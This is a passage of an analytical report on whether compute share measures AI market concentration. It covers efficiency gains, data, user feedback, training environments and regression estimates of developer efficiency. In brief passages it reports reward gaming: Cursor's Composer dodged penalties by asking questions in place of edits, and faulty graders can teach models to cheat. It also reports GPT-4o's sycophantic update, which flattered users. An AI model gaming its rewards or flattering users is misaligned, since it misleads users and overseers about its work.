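Two holders' training runs may differ in size by much more than one laboratory's runs grow in a year. In Davidson's example, the efficiency gain rises from 2.5 to 3.3 when compute triples, so it grows roughly as C^0.26. If it kept growing at that rate, a run ten times larger than the 2025 model would have a gain of about 4.6. A rival that measured the new methods only at its own smaller scale would badly underestimate how much they helped the leader.

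### What scale dependence does to compute shares

Suppose two holders use the same method, and one trains with ten times as much compute as the other. If the method's gain over a reference method grows with training compute C as C^0.1, effective compute grows as C × C^0.1, or C^1.1. The larger holder then has 10^1.1, or about 12.6, times the effective compute of the smaller one, so raw compute share understates its lead. The table shows how the result changes with the strength of the effect.

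| How the gain changes with compute | Larger holder's effective compute, as a multiple of the smaller's | Smaller holder's share of their combined effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks as C^(−0.1) | 7.9 | 11.2% |
| Constant | 10 | 9.1% |
| Grows as C^0.1 | 12.6 | 7.4% |
| Grows as C^0.39 | 24 | 3.9% |

The last row uses the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM. If the reference were instead the Transformer that both holders use, the ratio would be exactly 10, but the difference in their models' performance would be the same.

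The switch from LSTMs to Transformers made a lead in compute more valuable. Ten times more compute lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 14% on the LSTM curve and by 19% on the Transformer curve. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small developers have.

This advantage comes from the size of a single training run, not from the number of chips a company owns. A company gets no extra gain from scale if it spends ten times as much compute as its rival on ten models of the same size as the rival's, or if it uses most of its chips to serve customers.

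Large holders may also use their compute less carefully. Meta used about 31 million H100 GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 performed as well or better after 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to Josephson, the most important methods DeepSeek used work best at scale. DeepSeek's run was evidently large enough to benefit from them, although it was much smaller than Meta's.

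Smaller developers can also find large savings. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretraining loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times fewer operations, at a cost of about $0.5 million. Its advantage ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. A specialised developer can focus on the tasks where its method does best. Magic could test only models with public weights, so the result does not show how it compares with Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

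Efficiency differences this large would outweigh a modest scale effect. If the gain is the same at every scale, a holder with a tenth of its rival's compute needs a method 10 times as efficient to match it. If the rival's gain grows as C^0.1, the smaller holder needs a method 12.6 times as efficient, still well below the 45-fold advantage that Magic reports on research papers. If the gain grows as C^0.39, it needs one 24 times as efficient.

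## Data, user feedback and training environments as multipliers

Besides improving their methods, developers can make training more efficient by using filtered and synthetic text, private archives, expert-written examples, records of users' choices, and training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring).

A compute-equivalent gain measures data, user feedback and training environments on the same scale, but they affect competition differently. Some substitute for compute, so a rival with more chips can get the same result by training for longer. Others make each operation more productive in a way that extra chips can't replace. How much they change shares of effective compute also depends on whether rivals can buy or copy them.

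### Millidge's argument that progress comes from data

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. The open model family Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as the older Llama 2 family, also open, but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages and probably knows more about things like obscure forum posts, which tests don't cover.

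Millidge concedes that the argument relies on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

In 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment much like this. It used one public model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each model's score was its average on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

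| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Efficiency gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

This supports Millidge's view that data contributed more than model design. But, as in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the separate gains do not multiply. Their product is 44-fold, and the joint gain is only a third of that.

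The largest of these runs was also about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. It also suggests that newer designs helped mainly by making enormous training runs possible, an effect that small runs can't show. The experiment did not cover synthetic data, expert work or post-training.

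Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that better data fully explains the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. But Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

### What filtering is worth

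Filtering keeps the documents most likely to help a model and discards the rest. Recent experiments find moderate gains. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses neuron activity in a small existing model to choose documents. Its average efficiency gain over other selection methods was between 1.27 and 2.42, and its largest gain over random selection on one benchmark was 3.7.

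Those gains account only for compute used in the training run. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) argues that the compute used to choose the data should also be counted. It gives the example of two plans that each train with 100 units of compute, one of which uses another 20 units for selection. That plan uses 120 units in total, so a training gain of g falls to g / 1.2. A gain of 1.27 becomes 1.06, and a gain of 2.42 becomes 2.02. A developer that trains many models on the same selected data can divide the selection compute among them, which gives large holders a small advantage.

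The gain from strict data filtering may shrink as compute grows. A strict filter can discard 98% of a web crawl, so a long training run must repeat the remaining text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that unfiltered text outperformed strictly filtered text when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend, and suggests that the disagreement comes from the other 2025 study's reliance on extrapolation. If the gain shrinks with scale, strict filtering helps holders with little compute most.

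*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes between data curation that lets a model reach the same result with less data and curation that raises the best result it can reach. It finds that curation raises the best result only when it corrects a mismatch between the training data and the target tasks. If curation only saves data, a rival with worse data but more chips can catch up by training for longer, but more training on the wrong mixture won't correct a mismatch.

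Choosing data for one target can also harm performance on another. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes such a case in the development of a 120-billion-parameter model. The developers used a data selector with a reported eightfold reduction in compute on an English web collection. The selector scored text by an English-oriented standard and would have left the model with too little text in Indian languages, so the developers did not apply it to that text.

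Filtering gives developers little lasting advantage when they publish the filtered data. Anyone can download the text datasets that Dwarkesh Podcast tested, including the one that produced its 12-fold gain.

### Synthetic text and private archives

A developer that runs short of good text can use a language model to write more, usually by rephrasing existing web documents. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 trained models. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster.

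The method doesn't require a frontier model. The same study found that models with more than about 8 billion parameters do not necessarily write better training data. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a company with its own data-curation platform, likewise found that a better rephrasing model did not reliably produce better data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb data outperformed 8-billion-parameter models trained on other data. Smaller developers can therefore copy the technique, although good results depend on know-how that companies may keep private.

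*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) considers a developer with only 200 million tokens of real text but unlimited compute. Simply rephrasing this text reduced the amount needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.48. More elaborate methods, such as stitching rewrites into longer documents, raised the factor to between 1.64 and 1.80. These methods substitute compute for data, so they most benefit those with spare chips.

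Rephrasing documents can't add facts they lack. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and expects developers to rely increasingly on private material held by companies, universities and governments. Developers can license this material or create their own collections, as Anthropic did by scanning books. The essay argues that frontier models have been similar because they learned from much the same internet, and that exclusive archives will make them diverge. It does not estimate how much compute such an archive would save.

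*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) gives an indirect estimate of how much compute access to data is worth. When models could search their own pretraining documents while answering MMLU questions, they did as well on average as models with 4.86 times the pretraining compute. For the largest model, the factor was 2.88. The owner of a private archive might get a similar benefit by connecting it to any developer's model, in which case the advantage would go to the owner and not the developer.

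Private data may also become easier to recreate. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, says that much of it records human work such as calling customers or conducting surveys. Competitors can increasingly have AI repeat that work. McGrew makes an exception for data that customers entrust to a company to use on their behalf, such as their financial portfolios. Such data improve the service without teaching a model general skills.

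### Expert work

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Experts can improve quality by writing better solutions than the web contains, and coverage by demonstrating tasks whose steps nobody has published. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

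Most of this work is very specific. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and mentions job listings for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. A large collection of such examples might be worth a lot of compute for the skill it covers but almost none for other skills.

But rivals can often hire the same experts. The data company Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from makers of AI models, and Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laboratories can also lose access to such suppliers. SemiAnalysis reports that Scale AI once worked for all the leading laboratories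 and had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but that Meta has since absorbed most of the company.

### Learning from users

Records of users' choices are harder to buy, because a developer gets them by running a popular product. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses them to train its Composer model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's parameters, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

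Cursor first used this approach for Tab, its tool for suggesting edits, and calls it highly effective there without giving figures. For Composer 1.5, it compared versions on live users and found that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are worthwhile product improvements, but converting them into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much extra training would have had the same effect.

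Users' reactions can also reward the wrong behaviour. At one point Composer avoided penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with its Copilot assistant, where optimising for the share of suggestions that users accepted could favour short, simple ones. GitHub therefore also began to optimise for the number of accepted characters that users kept. The new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

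A huge user base does not prevent an update from making a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

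The usual safeguards did not stop the release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

More ratings reduce random error but not bias. Suppose 60% of users approve of a certain style of answer. With 10,000 independent ratings, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.5 percentage points, and with a million it is about 0.05. Another 99 million ratings would reduce the standard error by less than 0.05 points. If users overrate flattering answers by five points, the estimated approval of those answers will be five points too high however many users rate them.

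A large user base still helps a developer collect examples of rare tasks and learn quickly. Jackson and colleagues say their signal is noisy and requires large batches. If Cursor collected a batch in five hours, a product with 1% of its traffic would need about three weeks. The method therefore favours developers with many users, but the returns from any single signal probably level off once the batches are large enough. Cursor's published comparison doesn't test this, because it shows only the effect of one update, not of different amounts of feedback.

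### The market for training environments

Developers can't replace users' reactions with compute alone, but they can simulate much of the rest of a job. A training environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, a spreadsheet program or a code repository with a bug. Each task in it has instructions and a grader, such as a test that checks whether the code now works.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at training-environment companies and AI laboratories for an article that Epoch AI published in January 2026. They report the following prices.

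| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract for one quarter | often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Environments mostly multiply the effect of compute instead of substituting for it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the environment company Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task in training. At that rate, training on a set of 10,000 tasks would cost $24 million, on top of the $2 million to $20 million to buy them. If a task has a faulty grader, the model may learn to cheat, and the compute is wasted.

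A task must also be the right difficulty for the model. Common training methods work by comparing better and worse attempts, so they don't work if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. Developers therefore have to keep buying or building harder tasks as their models improve, and tasks that suit a leading developer's model may be too hard for a follower's.

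Exclusive rights to the 10,000 tasks would cost $8 million to $100 million, which a large laboratory could easily afford but a small one might not. The rights cover only those tasks, however, and a rival can commission similar ones. Some developers now build more of their environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Companies with their own products, such as Cursor, can also use data from their users to design tasks. Salesforce and Slack know the unusual cases in their software better than any outsider, so a laboratory with such a partner may get environments that rivals can't easily copy.

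Spending on environments is growing quickly but remains small next to spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, whereas OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. willdepue estimates that all developers together pay outside data suppliers roughly $7 billion a year. Besides money, a new entrant needs to be able to manage experts and check their work, which interviewees found harder than recruiting them.

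### How far skills carry over

The evidence points to only partial transfer between training environments, so a lead in programming environments may not soon become a general lead. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of training environments, finds that transfer to a field depends on how much pretraining covered that field. Fields with little coverage, such as abstract logic, barely benefit from training in other fields. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly draws out knowledge the model already has.

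One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other capabilities. Forethought calls generalisation from reinforcement learning "fairly limited". In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Millidge is more optimistic and says that researchers already see such generalisation in practice.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that developers can improve results in unfamiliar fields by choosing training environments with richer information and more complex planning. Reasoning step by step during training also helps. Extra training on selected fields before reinforcement learning reduces forgetting but weakens generalisation to other fields.

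### Leading in one field with modest compute

Composer shows how far a company with relatively little compute can get by concentrating on one field. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot had made available for download, and continued pretraining it on mostly code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning in copies of its own editor. In a test on a smaller model, more pretraining on code led to higher rewards in the later reinforcement learning.

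Cursor also had a better idea than most developers of what to train for. It built its internal benchmark from its engineers' real sessions. The median task required changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public benchmarks, but its description was much shorter than the descriptions in those benchmarks. These tasks measure whether a model can handle programmers' vague requests.

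The next version, Composer 2.5, ranked first on one difficult programming benchmark and third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, leading models at the time, at a fraction of their price. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods, so the results don't show how much Cursor's user data contributed. The results also depend on Moonshot's pretraining compute, which a table of Cursor's chips would leave out.

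Suppose one developer has 50 units of physical compute and another has 5. If specialised data make the smaller developer 12 times as efficient at programming, it has 60 units of effective compute in that field and a narrow lead. In medicine or law, where it has no such data, it still has 5 units to the larger developer's 50. Part of Cursor's advantage comes from giving up breadth. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* explains that a model has limited capacity, and Cursor devotes all of it to software engineering.

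Larger developers can specialise too. In an essay, willdepue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused work on data and training tasks. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics, although the model trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. To extend a lead from one field to another, a developer must usually collect new examples and build new environments, and a larger rival can do that in many fields at once.

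## How much efficiency differs between developers

Cursor's models show that a developer can be unusually efficient in one field. Premise 3 is about efficiency across fields, and its first half is that developers with equal compute would get about equal capability from it at any given moment. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this on a large sample of models. In the paper, "secret sauce" means private techniques that let one company get more from each operation than its rivals.

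### A regression on 809 models

The sample covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Capability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, corrected for guessing. Training compute comes from the formula 6ND. In simplified notation, the regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + β × log₁₀(C) + p + d + e

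The left side is the log-odds of a score y, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. C is training compute, and a is a constant. The other terms divide up whatever compute does not explain:

- p is the same for all models released in one of three periods, so it captures progress that developers share.
- d is the same for all of one developer's models. It captures private data, engineering skill and access to good teacher models.
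- e is what remains for each individual model.

Ten developers have their own d. The rest fall into groups by the average compute of their models, and the group of small developers is the baseline.

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times more compute would take a model from 50% to 69%. Dividing any of the other terms by β and raising 10 to the result turns it into a compute-equivalent gain. For shared progress between the first period (to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024), the term is 0.692:

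10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period thus needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last to reach the same score. This figure is rough, because the mix of models in each period probably affects it. The gain for the middle period is already 7.8, which would implausibly mean that shared progress stopped in mid-2024.

### Estimated gaps between developers

The table converts the developer terms in the same way. The intervals use the published standard errors and treat β as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

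| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

All ten are estimated to be more efficient than the small developers, and the differences among the ten are large. But the estimates are least certain for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the companies that matter most for concentration. Their models probably used so much more compute than any small developer's that the comparison depends heavily on the exact value of β.

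At equal compute, a 60-fold difference in efficiency is the difference between scoring 50% and 80%, so it does not mean that Microsoft's models were 60 times better.

The ranking also depends on model size. In the full sample, Microsoft is about six times as efficient as OpenAI. When Mertens and colleagues restrict the sample to the larger models of the named developers, their coefficients imply that OpenAI is about three times as efficient as Microsoft. That sample has only 61 models, but they are closer to frontier models. Microsoft's high factor in the full sample reflects skill at making small models, which may not carry over to large ones.

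Compute share would understate concentration if the biggest developers were also the most efficient, but the evidence here weakly suggests they are less efficient. Developers whose models were ten times larger had efficiency factors 6.6 points lower on average, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Models from the same company

Which developer made a model accounts for 14% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on whether the sample includes all developers or just the named companies. Compute accounts for 32% to 45%. Most of the rest, 36% to 47% of the total, comes from differences between models that are not explained by compute, release period or developer.

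Among the named developers, a model at the 90th percentile of these individual differences gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th, so a company's average efficiency is a poor guide to the efficiency of any one of its models. GPT-4.5, for instance, was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models. Specialisation, fine-tuning and luck could all contribute to these differences.

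This residual also includes errors in the data, because overestimating a model's compute makes it look inefficient. The 41-fold range therefore partly reflects how little outsiders know about each model's compute.

### How the data could mislead

Many of the 809 models are not independent evidence. On the leaderboard, 770 entries descend from 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues assign each derivative the token count of its base. When a small developer fine-tunes a Llama model, the regression uses Meta's training compute for that model, even though the small developer used very little. The baseline for the comparison therefore consists partly of other companies' work.

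Teacher models create the opposite problem. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, and 6ND leaves out the compute used for OpenAI's models. Microsoft did get more capability from its own compute, but a developer without access to a strong teacher model could not have done the same.

The study's main example of progress below the frontier has this weakness too. Among the named developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The second figure corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens for a model with four billion parameters. Nvidia needed so few because it removed parts of a larger trained model and distilled the original into what was left. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train that larger model.

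Another weakness is that the analysis relies on one exam, MMLU-Pro. If a developer's data happened to suit the exam's questions and raised its score from 50% to 60%, the regression would show a 3.3-fold efficiency gain, even if the developer's models had improved at nothing else. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. Compute still explained most of the performance at the frontier, but the gap between individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

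The sample also ends early in the growth of reinforcement learning. The study excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data don't cover the compute they use while reasoning. When they are included, progress at the frontier appears less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor. The results therefore provide little evidence about the reasoning models that now dominate the frontier.

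### Why compute dominates at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This result comes from applying the regression to the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These percentages depend on the baseline from which performance is measured, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret.

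| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (30.2% to 84.6%) | +2.5 |

The entries do not add up exactly because of rounding. More compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose, but GPT-4.5's below-average efficiency offset part of that gain.

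This result depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues took their figure of 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose estimates they acknowledge are very uncertain. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out later. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, and β stays the same, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2. Compute would still matter most, but GPT-4.5 would look much more efficient.

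To check their results, Mertens and colleagues removed every model whose compute figure came from that website. DeepSeek-V3 is then the best model in the last period, and compute again contributes the most, at +1.5. But this check relies on a figure for DeepSeek-V3 that cannot be right.

### DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours

DeepSeek published the chip time for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800. Even if an H800 were as fast as an H100 and ran without pause at the 8-bit peak, it could have performed at most

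2.788 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times this maximum. This is probably because they multiplied by all 671 billion of its parameters, although the model is a mixture of experts and uses only a small part of them on each token. At a more realistic 20% of peak speed, the run comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of the study's figure.

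With this lower figure, the extra compute accounts for only about 0.6 of the 1.8 increase in log-odds over Llama 2 70B, from a score of 30.2% to 73.2%. (The paper's table gives a total of 2.5, which does not match those scores.) So for models with public weights, better methods and data explain more of the improvement than compute does. The correction also casts doubt on DeepSeek's last place in the table of developers. If the same mistake affects its other models, its true factor could be more than ten times the 2.3 listed.

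DeepSeek's GPU-hours are better evidence than most estimates of training compute, but they measure chip time, not operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many hours on H100s, but this does not mean that DeepSeek achieved an 11-fold compute-equivalent gain. Josephson lists three techniques behind DeepSeek's result: a mixture of experts, a form of attention that needs less memory, and mixed-precision training. The last saves time but not operations, so it counts towards utilisation.

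Some of the gap also reflects timing. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1, and if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, shared progress over those months would account for a factor of about 2. Meta also has the lowest efficiency of the nine developers with a reported coefficient in the regression on larger models. The comparison therefore shows that DeepSeek trained far more efficiently than Meta, but not that it trained more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic.

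Finally, the GPU-hours cover only one run, which about 2,000 H800s could have finished in two months once DeepSeek had found the right design, data and settings. The total omits the experiments that led to those choices, any failed runs, and the training of any model whose outputs DeepSeek learned from. The low figure therefore indicates how much compute a rival would need to repeat the run with the same choices, not how much a developer would need to reach that point independently.

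### Anthropic's claim to be more efficient

McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. This suggests that outsiders have underestimated Anthropic's efficiency. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov now guesses that they took half as much chip time as that estimate assumed and used 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, which together would cut the number of operations to about a quarter.

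The same overestimate for every developer would leave their relative efficiency unchanged, but McCandlish could speak only for Anthropic.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it has no access to their training data. McCandlish made the remark while arguing for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and acknowledged that publishing the figures hurt Anthropic competitively. Even so, the claim is only an informed guess. Anthropic may have some idea of what other companies do from staff who move between them, but it also has an interest in appearing efficient.

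Test scores are consistent with the claim but cannot prove it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which could explain the three-point gap. More importantly, neither company has said how much compute these two models took. Nesov thinks the Fable models probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

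Comparing Claude models with older models also would not show whether Anthropic is more efficient than its contemporaries. Claude models trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP used less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year across the industry, the compute needed for a given result would fall fivefold in about 11 months. Many of these Claude models came out at least that long after Grok 4, so Anthropic might have matched it through shared progress alone.

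### Growth over time and gaps at one moment

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute drives the frontier. In the post that accompanied McCandlish's statement, Kaplan instead says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心. Kaplan also thinks a company that put no limits on its own research could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run.

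The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Such a decomposition attributes most of the growth to whichever factor grew most. By the study's estimates, the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold between the first period and the last, while shared efficiency improved 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 81% of their combined growth. If training compute only doubles in the next year while efficiency improves sixfold, compute's share will drop to 28%, although each operation will be worth as much as before.

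The two accounts still differ somewhat on the years they both cover. The errors in the GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 figures both exaggerate the role of compute, so Kaplan may be right about part of that period too. Anthropic has not published enough to test this. 自由時報 notes that the company did not say which new methods its models used or how much each contributed.

Kaplan also distinguishes the compute used in a single training run from the compute a company has. Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore need a very large stock of chips even if none of its training runs was especially large.

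Neither account directly measures the efficiency gap between developers at the same moment, which premise 3 requires. The clearest example of such a gap is from the summer of 2025, when GPT-5, released about a month after Grok 4, matched it with an estimated fifth of the compute. At a sixfold annual rate, shared progress would improve efficiency by only about 16% in a month, so nearly all of the difference must come from the two developers' methods or from errors in the estimates. The regression, however, had ranked xAI slightly ahead of OpenAI. Either that ranking was wrong, which its wide intervals allow, or the order had changed within months.

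Such changes are plausible, because developers adopt major techniques at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum thread with later additions, separates the capability index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. The author suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. A regression that gives each company one fixed efficiency factor cannot capture such a lead, and its average may not describe the company accurately either before or after the jump.

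Efficiency gaps of this size can cancel or reverse a lead in compute among the leading developers. In Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the developer with the most compute of the five had 2.8 times as much as the one with the least. The central efficiency estimates for the same five companies, from Meta's to xAI's, also differ by a factor of 2.8, and the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 was about fivefold.

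Differences in efficiency matter less when comparing the leaders with small developers. In the study's sample, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, far more than any developer's estimated advantage in efficiency. The central estimates also put every named company ahead of the small developers in efficiency. Unequal efficiency therefore adds to the leaders' advantage over small developers, but leaves the order among the leaders uncertain.

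## Whether owning compute also produces better methods

Mertens and colleagues found weak signs that developers with larger models are less efficient, but compute share might still predict who will be efficient later. Developers find better training methods largely by testing ideas, which takes chips, so a developer with more chips should find more good methods and gradually gain a lead in efficiency as well. Compute share would then understate the leaders' long-run advantage.

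Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Chinese and open-model companies find it harder to run experiments because they have less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

### Labour and R&D compute

How much such a gap matters depends on how far good researchers can make up for missing chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

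rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Software progress here means improvement in training efficiency, and labour includes work done by AI. In the Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a fourfold gain in labour would mean AI was as useful to a company as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI.

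The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling R&D compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. A developer with a tenth of its rival's R&D compute and equal labour would improve its methods at 35% of the rival's pace. To keep up, it would need about 6.6 times the rival's labour.

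Under this formula, labour and compute can replace each other without limit, which may overstate how interchangeable they are. Researchers need compute to find out whether their ideas work, and chips are no use without ideas to test. The table compares the formula with two stricter ones, starting from a developer whose inputs are in balance. The middle column uses 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute), which makes replacement harder. In the last column, the inputs can't replace each other at all.

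| Change in inputs | Progress under Greenblatt's formula | Replacement is harder | No replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.46 times | 1.38 times | no change |
| Twice the R&D compute | 1.37 times | 1.29 times | no change |
| Twice both | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Ten times the labour | 3.5 times | 2.0 times | no change |
| Ten times the R&D compute | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | no change |

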